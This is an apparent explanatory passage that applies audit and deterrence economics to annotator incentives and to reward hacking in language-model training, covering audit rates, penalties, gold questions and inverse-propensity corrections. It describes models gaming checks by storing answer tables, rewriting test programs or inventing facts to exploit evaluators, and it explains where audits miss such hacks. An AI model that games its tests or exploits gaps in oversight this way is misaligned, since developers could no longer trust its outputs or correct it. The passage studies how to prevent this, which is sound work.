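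In a two-year trial, the researchers changed the audit system at a random half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew this rate. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees, the next quarter 40,000, and the more accurate half 52,500.

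False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly on plants in the trial than on their other clients. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties from the regulator.

The reward for accuracy was modest compared with the penalties in Becker's argument. The best auditors earned 50% more than the worst, with a recheck rate of one in five. The trial tested the four changes together, so it doesn't show that rechecks and a small bonus would be enough by themselves. If plants could still have chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence from outside the randomised comparison that paying for accuracy improved the reports further.

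A developer who buys expert reviews from an outside firm is in a similar position to the regulator. If the team whose model is under review chooses the firm and can replace it, the firm has a reason to judge the model leniently.

### Is certainty more important than severity?

In Becker's argument, a larger penalty can replace a higher audit probability, but many criminologists think that people respond much more to the probability. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice's digest of a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, ranks the certainty of being caught far above the punishment as a deterrent. Nagin's later chapter, *Deterrence*, specifies that the relevant certainty is that of apprehension, which is only the first of several steps towards punishment.

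Nagin rejects many older studies because they can't separate the effect of punishment on crime from the effect of crime on punishment, or deterrence from the effect of locking offenders up. Five studies avoid these problems. Three of them found no clear effect of harsher sentences. In one of these, young men's estimates of their risk of jail for car theft rose by an average of 5.2 percentage points once they were old enough for adult courts, but there was no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing. A fourth study examined a Californian law that imposes a very long sentence for a third serious offence. Arrest rates were about 20% lower among people with two such convictions than among similar people with one, though the cost of imprisoning someone for 25 years or more probably far exceeded the benefit.

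The fifth was a randomised trial on people who owed court fines. A credible and imminent threat of a short time in jail made them much more likely to pay. Nagin concludes that increases in punishment deter less as the punishment grows, so the first few days in jail deter much more than a twenty-first year added to a twenty-year sentence.

This supports only part of the case against large penalties. The evidence on severity comes mostly from longer prison sentences, where offenders may ignore the added years because they are far in the future, so it may not apply to a deduction from this week's pay. Mild punishments also have to be imposed to deter anyone, as the Indonesian audits show. An arrest that never leads to conviction has little legal force, so comparing arrest rates with sentence lengths can understate the effect of severity by treating it separately from the probability that anyone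 will serve the sentence.

Laboratory experiments can vary the certainty and severity of punishment separately. Mungan (2017), in *The certainty versus the severity of punishment, repeat offenders, and stigmatization*, points out that their results don't match what criminologists commonly believe, and offers an explanation that could reconcile the difference. One possible reason is that punishment has consequences the law doesn't set. Nagin notes that people who are arrested can lose their reputation, their job and the respect of their family, whatever the sentence.

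Suppose a contractor who is caught loses 10 in pay and the equivalent of 40 in reputation. At an audit probability of 2%, the expected loss is 1. Doubling the audit probability raises it to 2, but doubling the deduction raises it only to 1.2. Certainty will then appear to deter much more than severity, even though the contractor is calculating exactly as Becker assumed. Becker inferred from the same pattern that offenders enjoy risk, but the loss of reputation explains it without that assumption. Anonymous participants in an experiment with small fines have no reputation to lose, so the pattern could disappear there.

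Researchers agree less about the speed of punishment. NSI (2024) ranks it after likelihood and ahead of severity. Nagin considers its effect unclear even in theory, because people often prefer to get a punishment over with.

### Gold questions

Many of the people who produce AI feedback are annotators, paid to grade a model's outputs or say which of two answers is better. Developers use their judgments to train a reward model, which can then cheaply check every output. An annotator paid for each judgment has a reason to skim. Reading the answers properly is a hidden action, and a careless judgment looks just like a careful one.

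A gold question is an item whose answer the developer already knows, hidden among the annotator's ordinary tasks. Because the annotator can't tell which items are gold questions, an incentive to do well on them encourages good work on every task. Planted violations can keep an auditor alert in the same way. Duflo and colleagues didn't need to plant anything in Gujarat, because pollution varies enough that an auditor can't guess the right reading.

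Gold questions are cheaper than checking judgments afterwards because the developer can reuse them. Suppose 100 annotators each make 1,000 judgments a week at $1 each, and the developer wants to score ten judgments per annotator each week. Having an expert check ordinary judgments at $10 each would cost $10,000 a week. A bank of 200 gold questions would cost $2,000 once at the same rate, plus $1,000 a week for judgments that produce no new data. However, checking afterwards also corrects the labels the expert examines, and gold questions become less useful as annotators recognise them or tell each other the answers.

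A good gold question has a clear answer. Suppose an annotator must get at least eight of ten gold questions right each week to pass. Someone who reads carefully and is right 95% of the time will pass 99% of the time, while someone who just picks the longer answer and is right 60% of the time will pass 17% of the time. But many comparisons between AI answers are close, and careful annotators may agree with an expert on only 75% of them. If the gold questions were that hard, 47% of careful annotators would fail. If the gold questions are much clearer than the rest, they may stand out, and the developer will learn only how people perform on easy items.

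### Why rewards for agreement require more checks

Expert answers are expensive, so developers have a reason to compare annotators with one another instead. Economists and computer scientists have designed many rules that pay annotators based on such comparisons, an approach called peer prediction. The simplest rule pays an annotator for giving the same answer as a colleague. If everyone else reads carefully, an annotator can best match them by reading carefully too, so the developer doesn't need an expert.

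But annotators can also match one another by all being careless in the same way. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied students who grade each other's essays. Reading an essay takes effort, but its length and formatting are visible at a glance. If all students grade by length, they will agree perfectly without reading the essays.

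More elaborate rules subtract the agreement that two people would reach by chance, which penalises students who give every essay the same grade. This doesn't stop students from grading by length, because length varies from essay to essay just as quality does. Gao and colleagues prove that no rule based only on students' reports can guarantee that honest grading is their most rewarding outcome, unless the designer knows in advance how their observations are distributed. The reports alone don't show whether students are agreeing about quality or about something else.

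Experts can break the tie by checking some items. For the items they don't check, the developer can either pay annotators for agreeing with each other, so that every judgment carries some incentive, or pay them a fixed amount regardless of the answer. Gao and colleagues found that paying for agreement never needs fewer checks than paying a fixed amount under any of the existing rules they examined, even though it seems to use more information.

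Suppose an annotator values the effort of properly reading two AI answers at 10 cents and gets a $1 bonus for matching the expert on a checked item. A careful reader matches the expert 85% of the time, and someone who picks the longer answer does so 60% of the time. Careful reading therefore earns an average of 25 cents more on a checked item. If pay for unchecked items is fixed and each item is checked with probability *p*, careful reading is worthwhile when 0.25*p* ≥ 0.10, so the developer must check at least 40% of items, regardless of what other annotators do.

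Now suppose the developer also pays $1 for matching a colleague on each unchecked item, and all the colleagues pick the longer answer. An annotator who joins them will match every time. One who reads carefully will match only 60% of the time, and so loses 40 cents on each unchecked item. Careful reading pays only if

0.25*p* ≥ 0.10 + 0.40(1 − *p*), or *p* ≥ 0.77.

The payment for agreement rewards annotators for doing what the others do, so the expert checks have to outweigh that reward as well as the effort of reading carefully. A less demanding goal is to make everyone better off when all read carefully than when all skim, in the hope that they will settle on careful reading. If careful readers match each other 85% of the time, this takes a check rate of 62.5%, still well above 40%.

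In general, let *c* be the cost of effort, *G* the extra reward that effort earns on a checked item, and *L* the loss from disagreeing with careless colleagues. The two thresholds are then *c*/*G* and (*c* + *L*)/(*G* + *L*). The second is larger whenever effort is worthwhile on an item that is certain to be checked.

The result assumes that the organiser can give out rewards for free, as a teacher can with grades, and checks every report with the same probability. Evidence on how people behave under peer prediction is mixed. Gao and colleagues cite several studies in which participants reported honestly and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers. They also cite a peer-grading system that relied on checks by teaching assistants and worked well over three years in a large class.

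Comparisons between annotators can still save expert time if some annotators serve as a reference for others. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues in which experts check a top layer of students, whose grades are used to check the next layer, and so on down. Honest grading at the top makes honest grading the only stable outcome below, provided every student knows which layer they are in. A developer could use the same structure by checking a few senior annotators closely and paying the rest for agreeing with them.

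### Checking rare answers more often

A fixed check rate works badly when nearly all items deserve the same verdict. Suppose annotators decide whether each passing solution is sound or a hack, and 95% of the solutions are sound. A careful annotator who is right 90% of the time will be right less often than one who says "sound" to everything. A bonus for matching the expert's verdict then pays the lazy annotator more than the careful one, and a bigger bonus widens the gap.

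Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, made this precise for students who give one of two grades. A student receives a reward *R* if a check takes place and the grade matches that of a teaching assistant, and nothing otherwise. Let *c* be the cost of effort, *P*₂ the probability that two careful graders both give the rarer grade, and *P*₁ the probability that the first gives the common grade and the second the rarer one. The lowest fixed check rate that makes careful grading worthwhile is

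*p* = (*c*/*R*)/(*P*₂ − *P*₁).

If this is above 1, no check rate is high enough. If *P*₂ is smaller than *P*₁, no reward is large enough either. Zarkoob and colleagues prove that the scheme that needs the least expert time varies the check rate with the grade a student reports. Only checked students can earn the reward, so a higher check rate makes a grade more attractive to report, and checking the rarer grade more often removes the advantage of always giving the common one.

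The table applies their model to the verdicts on code. Annotators and experts are each right 90% of the time, and the bonus is 50 times the cost of effort.

| Solutions that are sound | Fixed check rate | Check rate for "sound" | Check rate for "hack" | Items checked at the varying rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 80% | 25% | 5.1% | 14.5% | 7.5% |
| 95% | impossible | 9.2% | 56.6% | 15.8% |

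When several students grade the same essay, the best scheme sometimes leaves one student unchecked even though the assistant has already graded the essay to check another. Extra checks on the common grade would again give students a reason to report that grade without reading the essay, and the organiser would have to check the rarer grade even more often to compensate.

A developer chooses the gold questions before the annotator answers, so it can't vary their rate with the answer. It can get the same effect by paying a larger bonus for spotting a hack than for recognising sound code. If 95% of solutions were sound, the bonus for a hack would have to be about six times as large. Alternatively, the developer could make half of the gold questions hacks. An annotator who always answered "sound" would then fail half of them, but annotators who noticed the mix would have a reason to report hacks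 too readily on ordinary items.

### What an employer can take away

None of these schemes fines anyone, and there are good reasons not to. Suppose the developer used the coding example's 2% audit rate and penalty of 50, fining annotators $50 for each disagreement with an expert. An annotator who makes 1,000 judgments a week at $1 each would face about 20 checks. Even a careful annotator disagrees with the expert 15% of the time, so they would lose about $150 of their $1,000 in a typical week and much more in an unlucky one. Few people would take the job on those terms. Many countries also restrict what an employer can deduct from wages, and an annotator who owed more than they had earned could quit without paying. Liability is therefore limited in practice, since an employer can withhold a bonus, refuse further work or dismiss someone, but can't collect fifty times the pay for a judgment.

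The developer can, however, offer a bonus of that size. In the earlier example, a $1 bonus made careful reading worth an extra 25 cents per check. A larger bonus raises this amount in proportion, so the developer can check less often.

| Bonus for matching the expert | Items checked | Average bonus per judgment | Expert cost per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | $0.34 | $4.00 |
| $5 | 8% | $0.34 | $0.80 |
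| $50 | 0.8% | $0.34 | $0.08 |

The average bonus stays the same, while the cost of experts falls by 98%. Large, rare rewards therefore save as much on checks as large, rare penalties would, but they make pay less predictable. With the $50 bonus, careful reading raises an annotator's average income by $100 a week, just enough to compensate for the effort, while chance typically moves weekly income up or down by about $130. An annotator would need many weeks to learn from experience that careful reading raises their income, and might give up before then.

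Dismissal can cost an annotator far more than a lost bonus if the job is better than the alternatives. Suppose it pays $200 a week more than the annotator could earn elsewhere and will last ten weeks, and skimming saves $100 worth of effort a week. If the developer dismisses anyone who fails the weekly test of ten gold questions, an annotator who skims in the first week has an 83% chance of losing nine weeks of extra pay, worth $1,800. A careful annotator has an 11% chance of being dismissed by mistake during the ten weeks, so the developer might prefer to dismiss people only after two failures.

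If the job paid no more than other work, the annotator would lose little by being dismissed, so the threat of dismissal would not deter them. Higher pay without checks doesn't help either. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely. The threat also stops working at the end of a contract, since an annotator in the last week of a project has no future pay to lose. A developer can still deter them by holding back part of the bonus until after scoring the final week's gold questions.

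## What an audit does to a model in training

People who expect an audit can change how they work before it happens, but a model in training can't respond in advance. Its parameters change only when the training algorithm uses rewards to update them, so an audit affects the model only after a reviewer's verdict has changed the reward for an output the model has already produced. The terms of audit theory still apply, but several change meaning.

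| | Human contractor | Policy in training |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A person who chooses whether to hack | A rule that produces hacks with some probability |
| Penalty | A loss the person wants to avoid | A low reward for an audited output |
| Deterrence | The person decides not to hack | Updates make hacks less probable |
| Announcing the audit rate | Can change behaviour at once | Has no effect on the rewards |
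| Ending the audits | Removes the reason to comply | Has no effect until further training |

A prompt that mentions audits might change what a model writes, whether or not any audits take place. The model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, which can work in the developer's favour. A model that has learned to avoid hacks should keep avoiding them in use, where nobody audits it, as long as its tasks resemble those in training.

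Auditing 2% of a batch that contains 500 hacks catches about ten of them, and the other 490 keep their reward of 1. With a penalty of 50, each caught hack receives −49. The ten together receive −490, which cancels the total reward of the uncaught hacks but leaves each one's reward unchanged.

Because a language model uses the same parameters for every output, lowering the probability of ten caught hacks also lowers the probability of outputs like them. Penalising a stored table of answers on one task will probably make stored tables rarer on other tasks, but it may do little to stop the model from rewriting the test program. The penalty may also discourage honest solutions that use a lookup table.

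Audits in training match Becker's argument most closely in their average effect. Suppose the algorithm computes each advantage as the reward minus the group's average reward. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, prove that audits then affect the average update from a given batch only through each hack's probability of being audited times the amount an audit would deduct. This product is Becker's expected penalty, *pF*. Auditing 2% of outputs with a penalty of 50 therefore has the same average effect on the update as auditing 20% with a penalty of 5. The proof doesn't cover the usual form of GRPO, which also divides by the group's standard deviation.

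### When a model behaves as if it were rational

Economists often defend the assumption of rational agents by arguing that people need only behave as if they were calculating. Wang and Huang rely on this defence for AI models in their proof about neglected qualities, and they also propose a way to test it. A researcher would vary the model's computing budget and the rewards for different qualities, then look for combinations of choices that no single objective could explain.

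The description is fair for audits late in a long training run, if the audit policy has been stable and the model often produces the behaviour in question. Many small updates then average out the luck of individual audits, and when the expected penalty changes, the hack rate should move in the direction the theory predicts.

Deterrence is a poor description of how a model responds to a hack it has never tried. A contractor can learn about a 50-point penalty for tampering with the test program without ever tampering, but the model receives no penalty until it tampers and an audit catches it. At an audit rate of 2%, there is about an even chance that the first 34 attempts all escape, and each escape can make another attempt more likely. If the developer doubles the penalty, the change has no effect until an audit next catches a hack.

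### Dividing by the audit probability

A developer may want the average rewards that full review would produce without paying for full review. Let *w* be the cheap check's score for an output and *v* the score an expert would give it. Let *A* be 1 if the developer audits the output and 0 otherwise. The inverse-propensity correction sets the reward to

*w* + (*A*/*p*)(*v* − *w*).

An unaudited output keeps its initial score, *w*. If an expert audits the output and scores it *v*, the reward becomes *w* + (*v* − *w*)/*p*, where *p* is the probability of an audit. Since the correction is applied with probability *p*, the average reward is *w* + *p*(*v* − *w*)/*p* = *v*. The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published this method for survey sampling in 1952.

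For a hack, *w* is 1 and *v* is 0, so at an audit rate of 2%, a caught hack receives 1 − 1/0.02 = −49. This equals the gain of 1 minus a penalty of 50, which in Becker's argument is the smallest penalty that cancels the gain at that audit rate. Becker divides the gain by the chance of detection, just as the statistician divides the correction by the chance of sampling. The arithmetic is the same because each caught hack stands for 50 hacks, 49 of which nobody reviewed.

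Becker's condition differs in aim from the statistical correction, however. It sets a minimum penalty for deterrence, so a larger penalty deters too. On average, a penalty of *F* at audit rate *p* gives a hack the same reward as full review that scores it 1 − *pF*. A penalty of 100 at an audit rate of 2% therefore amounts to scoring every hack −1. The statistical correction can also raise rewards as well as lower them. If the tests reject a working solution, *w* is 0 and *v* is 1, so an audit raises the reward to 50, correcting a mistake which penalties alone would leave in place.

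The price of the correction is noise. The variance of *A* is *p*(1 − *p*), so the audit draw adds a variance of (*v* − *w*)²(1 − *p*)/*p* to the reward. For a hack, this comes to:

| Audit probability | Reward for a caught hack | Added variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2% | −49 | 49 | 7 |
| 0.1% | −999 | 999 | 32 |

Audits add no noise to the own rewards of outputs that the tests scored correctly, because *v* equals *w*. With 500 hacks in a batch and an audit rate of 2%, audits typically catch between seven and thirteen. The hacks' average reward is 0.3 with seven catches and −0.3 with thirteen. At an audit rate of 0.1%, about 61% of batches contain no audited hack, so every hack in them keeps its full reward. A single catch lowers the average to −1.

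In one arm of its experiments, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* tested audits without scaling up the correction to offset how infrequent they were. The researchers audited 5% of outputs and replaced their cheap scores with expert scores, but imposed no fine, so the average reward moved only a twentieth of the way towards the expert score. AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's in 68.0% of comparisons, against 66.6% without audits. In another arm with the same audit rate, the researchers also deducted 20 times the amount by which the cheap score exceeded the expert score, beyond a tolerance. This raised the figure to 70.9%, compared with 75.7% under full review.

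The fine in that experiment came close to the inverse-propensity correction, which at a 5% audit rate would replace the score and then deduct another 19 times the gap. But the fine was one-sided, with no extra adjustment when the original score was too low. The differences are small, and results with the fine varied by about two points across three runs, so the experiment gives only modest support for scaling up the correction.

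Li and colleagues tested the full correction in the Countdown-Code environment, starting from a model that hacked in about a quarter of its outputs. A passing output received a reward of 1.2, and a well-formed failure received 0.2. They wanted the average reward for a hack to be −0.8, so at an audit probability of 28%, a caught hack received 1.2 − 2/0.28 = −5.94. Hacks fell below 1% of outputs in all three runs.

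On new problems, models trained with the correction scored 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points lower than models trained with a different audit rule and about the same number of reviews. Models trained with full review scored within about two points of those trained with the different rule. Since full review and the correction have the same average effect on an update, Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the correction's randomness. Models trained with a second correction, which also matches full review on average but adjusts the advantages of whole groups, scored 8.0 to 11.5 points lower.

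### How many reviews to buy for measurement

The same formula can estimate the average quality of a model's outputs. The developer runs the cheap check on every output, reviews a random share, and averages the corrected scores. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) works out what share to review to get the most precise estimate for a given budget.

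Let *S* be the variance of the expert score across outputs, and *D* the average of (*v* − *w*)². For *n* outputs, the estimate has an average squared error of

(*S* − *D* + *D*/*p*)/*n*.

If a cheap check costs *c* and a review costs *C*, the total cost is *n*(*c* + *pC*). With a fixed budget, a larger share of reviews leaves money for fewer outputs, so the developer should minimise the product

(*c* + *pC*)(*S* − *D* + *D*/*p*).

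Multiplying this out gives two terms that depend on *p*. One is *pC*(*S* − *D*), which grows with the share of reviews, and the other is *cD*/*p*, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

*p* = √(*cD* / (*C*(*S* − *D*))).

Suppose half of the coding model's outputs are correct, so *S* is 0.25, and the tests disagree with the expert on 5% of outputs, so *D* is 0.05. If each test costs $0.01 and each review costs $10, the best share of outputs to review is about 1.6%. To get a standard error of one percentage point, the developer would test about 33,600 outputs and review 532 of them, for a total of about $5,650. Without the tests, the same precision would take 2,500 reviews and cost $25,000.

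Small departures from the best share matter little. Reviewing 2% would raise the cost of the same precision by less than 1%, whereas reviewing 20% would raise it by 60%. But the calculation assumes that testing is the only cost of further outputs. If generating each output cost another $0.09, the best share would be 5%.

The cheap test is useful only if its errors are small compared with the natural variation in quality. Angelopoulos and colleagues' exact condition is *D* < *SC*/(*C* + *c*), which is almost the same as *D* < *S* when reviews cost far more than tests. Suppose 98% of outputs are correct. A test that passes everything is then right 98% of the time, but *D* is 0.02 and *S* is 0.0196, so the developer should ignore the test and review every output in the sample. The developer has to guess *S* and *D* before buying any reviews, or estimate them from a first round.

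This derivation is about estimating an average. It includes no penalty and no gain from hacking, so the 1.6% is not an estimate of the audit rate needed to deter hacks or train a better model. It is close to the 2% in the running example only by coincidence.

### Rare failures

Reviews become less informative as failures become rare. Suppose 300 random reviews find no hacks. If the true hack rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer can therefore rule out rates of 1% or more with 95% confidence, but a batch of 10,000 could still contain nearly 100 hacks.

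If *n* reviews are all clean, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. The 300 reviews cost $3,000. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 reviews and $30,000, and lowering it to 0.01% would take about 30,000 reviews and $300,000. The tests can't reduce this cost, because they give hacks and correct solutions the same score.

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves a similar limit for calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. If a model has an error rate of *e*, no method can reliably detect a calibration gap as large as *e* with far fewer than 1/*e* labelled examples. For a model that errs 0.1% of the time, an evaluator therefore needs on the order of 1,000 labels to detect such a gap. The number of labels needed to measure the gap's size from a random sample can grow with 1/*e*².

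More AI evaluation can't, in general, replace the missing labels. Wang shows that a well-calibrated model and a badly calibrated one can produce identical answers and confidence scores, so any method that uses only these must be wrong about at least one of the models. Moya, Thornley and Lin's proof that hacks can't be identified from a training log has the same structure.

Audits also give a weaker training signal when hacks are rare. At a hack rate of 0.1%, a batch of 10,000 outputs contains about ten hacks, and auditing 2% of outputs catches about one hack every five batches. Between catches, training rewards every hack in full. So a developer who sees no hacks in several rounds of audits can't tell whether training has removed them or only made them too rare to show up.

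### Using reviews to retrain the cheap check

When 5% of outputs are hacks, the developer has to buy an average of 20 reviews, at $200, to catch one hack. A penalty uses that finding once. If the cheap check is a learned model, the developer can also add the finding to the check's training data to change the score of every similar later output. If the retrained check recognised half of the hacks, 250 of the 500 in the next batch would lose their reward without more expert time. The developer also wouldn't need to scale up their rewards, because the check scores all of them.

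Training reward predictors on human comparisons predates most work on audits in AI training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that in 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained them for Atari games and simulated robots, using human comparisons between short stretches of behaviour. Reward models trained on annotators' judgments still work this way.

Training the evaluator on more labels reduces exploitation. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* reports a test in which learned evaluators each picked the best of 64 answers, and some of the resulting gain in the evaluator's score was not matched by a gain in the expert score. The unmatched share was 42% for evaluators trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000. Two larger reward models stood in for the expert, so the experiment shows the value of more labels but doesn't include the errors that human reviewers make.

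But a learned check has blind spots, and training rewards the model for exploiting them. The same researchers trained models against two equally accurate evaluators, neither of which could verify facts. Models trained against the first invented details in response to 97% to 100% of questions about nonexistent laws, towns, novels and other things. Models trained against the second left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. An audit with an inverse-propensity correction would have avoided this bias on average, because the expert's verdict replaces the evaluator's score whatever the cause of the error.

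Retraining therefore has to continue as the model changes. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes a loop in which the developer refines the reward model with outputs from the updated language model and new human feedback. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* cites a 2025 study by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, which found that repeated rounds reduce exploitation of the reward model, but with diminishing gains.

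Recent statistical methods combine AI and human labels without requiring the AI labels to be unbiased. In Angelopoulos and colleagues' method, an AI rater can score every item while human scores on a sample correct the average. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) applies the same principle to regressions in which an AI model labels which cases received a treatment. The corrected averages are unbiased as long as every case has some chance of an audit, no matter how the AI's errors relate to the outcome. Both methods produce estimates rather than trained models, but they suggest that a developer can both retrain the check and correct its scores.

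The two uses of reviews support each other, because a better check needs smaller corrections, which add less noise. If retraining cut the disagreement between the tests and the expert from 5% of outputs to 1%, the estimate in the earlier example would cost about $1,330 instead of about $5,650. In training, the total variance that audits add to the rewards would fall by four fifths at any given audit rate.

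A developer who uses audit verdicts both to correct rewards and to retrain the check has to correct the rewards first. Suppose the developer retrains the check on this week's audited outputs and then rescores those outputs with it. The new scores may match the expert's verdicts on the audited outputs but still be wrong on the others, so the correction would be close to zero even though most of the errors remained. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow the cheap rater to change over time, but only on the basis of past data. Likewise, a developer should correct this week's rewards using this week's verdicts and the old check, and save the new check for the next batch.

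### When auditing only some outputs is enough

Moya and colleagues use audits to change the parameter update and leave the rewards unchanged. They use the hacks that audits catch to estimate which change in the parameters would make hacks more probable, then push the parameters in the opposite direction. When they audit at random, they divide each caught hack's contribution by the probability that it would be audited. This makes the estimate correct on average, as long as every passing output has some chance of being audited.

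This push could also make correct solutions rarer, because the same parameters produce both them and the hacks. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the push that would change how fast the pass rate grows, a step they call projection. If the tests never reject a correct solution, any probability taken from hacks then goes entirely to correct solutions.

In their theory, partial audits are enough if two conditions hold throughout training. First, a change that makes the audited hacks less likely must also make hacks overall less likely. Second, this effect must outweigh the reinforcement that hacks get from the tests. Audits of stored answer tables may fail the first condition if most hacks rewrite the test program instead.

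Their analysis also limits how large a share *h* of passing outputs can be hacks after training for a time *t*. If *k* measures the strength of the correction and *b* is the largest pressure from the tests towards hacks, then

*h*(*t*) ≤ *h*(0)e^(−*kt*) + (*b*/4*k*)(1 − e^(−*kt*)).

The first term shrinks toward zero as training continues. The second approaches *b*/(4*k*), so the result does not guarantee that hacks disappear while the pressure lasts. If *b* is 0.4 and *k* is 1, the limit is 10%, and doubling the strength of the correction halves it.

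In simulations with a small neural network, Moya and colleagues audited a fixed set of outputs throughout training. Hacks remained common when the set covered a small share of them, and almost disappeared when it covered more. Drawing a new random set for each round of audits avoids one weakness of a fixed set, because any hack could then be audited.

Researchers tested random audits on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, but the simple check covered only the last pair. Every prompt included a hint with the correct last pair and at least one error before it, so copying the hint would pass the check with a wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model answered 30.5% of the test problems correctly.

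| Training | Average audits per run | Correct answers | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check alone | 0 | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Correction, auditing every passing output | 293 | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Correction, auditing a quarter of passing outputs | 72 | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the passing outputs kept nearly all of the benefit. Without the projection, the model improved more slowly but ended with slightly more correct answers at both audit rates.

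The task made partial audits unusually effective. The prompts suggested one particular hack, so a few caught examples were probably representative of the rest. Hacks also made up 39% of outputs at the start, so even a small sample would contain some.

The experiment also did not test the large corrections that rare audits require. Moya and colleagues rescaled every correction to the length of the ordinary training step, or to a fixed minimum if that was longer. Since all passing outputs had the same audit probability *p*, this rescaling cancelled the division by *p*. A round with one caught hack therefore produced a correction of about the same size whether the audit rate was 25% or 100%.

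Moya and colleagues warn that small audit probabilities produce large weights and noisy estimates, so an individual correction may fail to reduce hacking even if corrections are right on average. Auditing a quarter of passing outputs is also a high rate when reviews are expensive. In a batch of 10,000 outputs with 6,000 passes, it would mean 1,500 reviews, which would cost $15,000 at $10 each. At a 2% audit rate, a training run as short as theirs would have included only about six audits.

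## Why very large penalties work badly in training

Two sets of experiments from 2026 found that very large penalties do worse than their average effect on an update suggests. If only that average mattered, Becker's argument would favour auditing 2% of outputs with a penalty of 50 over auditing 20% with a penalty of 5, because the first option needs a tenth of the reviews.

### Three audit policies with the same expected penalty

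The most direct test comes from *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, which held the expected penalty at 1 and varied the audit rate. The researchers trained a chat model with 1.7 billion parameters on scores from a learned reward model of the same size. An audit replaced the reward model's score with the expert score. If the reward model's score was higher by more than a set tolerance, the audit also deducted the penalty times the excess beyond that tolerance. Each policy had three training runs of 600 steps, with 512 outputs per step.

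To measure success, two AI judges from an unrelated model family compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on 300 prompts.

| Audit rate | Penalty | Audits per run | Trained model preferred | Cheap-score gain not matched by expert score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 0 | 66.6% | 41% |
| 2% | 50 | 6,100 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5% | 20 | 15,400 | 70.9% | 21% |
| 20% | 5 | 61,400 | 71.4% | 11% |

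The share of comparisons won rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.5. If only the expected penalty mattered, the share would not have risen. However, most of the rise came between audit rates of 2% and 5%, and the three runs at 5% differed from one another more than the runs at the other rates did. The results are therefore better evidence against the 2% policy than for a steady gain at every higher rate.

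The rare, severe audits reduced exploitation but barely improved the model's answers. They halved the share of the cheap-score gain that the expert score didn't match, but the expert score rose only from 1.67 to 1.72 standard deviations above the reference level. Becker would count this as successful deterrence, but a developer also wants the model to improve.

The three policies have the same expected penalty, but at $10 per review, auditing a run would cost about $61,000 at a 2% audit rate and $614,000 at 20%. The 5% policy gained the most per audit, about 0.28 percentage points per 1,000 audits, compared with 0.10 at 2% and 0.08 at 20%.

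### The effect of more expert scores

More frequent audits also bring more expert scores into training, which complicates the comparison. Suppose the initial score is 2 points too high and the tolerance is 1. The penalty then deducts 1 point on average under all three policies. But replacing the initial score with the expert score deducts another 0.04 points on average at an audit rate of 2%, and 0.4 at 20%. When the error is within the tolerance, this replacement is the only correction.

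The 5% audits raised the share of comparisons won by 4.3 points with the penalty and by 1.4 points without it, so the researchers concluded that deterrence accounts for most of the gain.

That conclusion is reasonable at 5%, but they didn't run the same control at 20%. Full review, which also had no penalty, gained 9.1 points. A straight line between the two no-penalty results predicts a gain of about 2.6 points at 20%, more than half of the 4.8 points gained there by audits with the penalty. If the first audits help more than later ones, the expert scores alone could account for nearly all of the 4.8 points.

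The difference between 2% and 5% is harder to explain this way. The extra expert scores should add no more than 1.4 points, but the share of comparisons won rose by 3.7 points.

### How a few outputs come to dominate an update

The researchers attribute part of the effect to the variance of the training signal. Their algorithm subtracts the average reward of the other outputs for the same prompt but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a large penalty enters the update at full size. The lowest advantage was −28.7 at an audit rate of 2%, −7.5 at 20% and −1.3 without audits.

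The tolerance was set so that about a tenth of the starting models' outputs exceeded it. At an audit rate of 2%, an early training step therefore had about ten audits and one penalty. At 20%, it had about 100 audits and ten penalties, each a tenth as heavy. When a step has only one penalty, the update depends on everything peculiar to the penalized answer, including its topic and phrasing as well as its fault, but some of these peculiarities cancel out when there are ten.

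A large penalty also affects unaudited outputs. Each prompt had eight outputs. If one output scores 28.7 below the average of the other seven, it lowers the baseline for each of them by 28.7/7, or 4.1, and raises their advantages by the same amount. Training then makes all seven more probable, whether they are good or bad.

Training algorithms often limit extreme updates, which removes some of the effect of a very large penalty. One common method caps the length of the whole update. If a penalty makes the update ten times as long as the cap allows, the algorithm divides every output's contribution by ten. Once the update reaches the cap, a larger penalty mainly reduces what the model learns from the rest of the batch.

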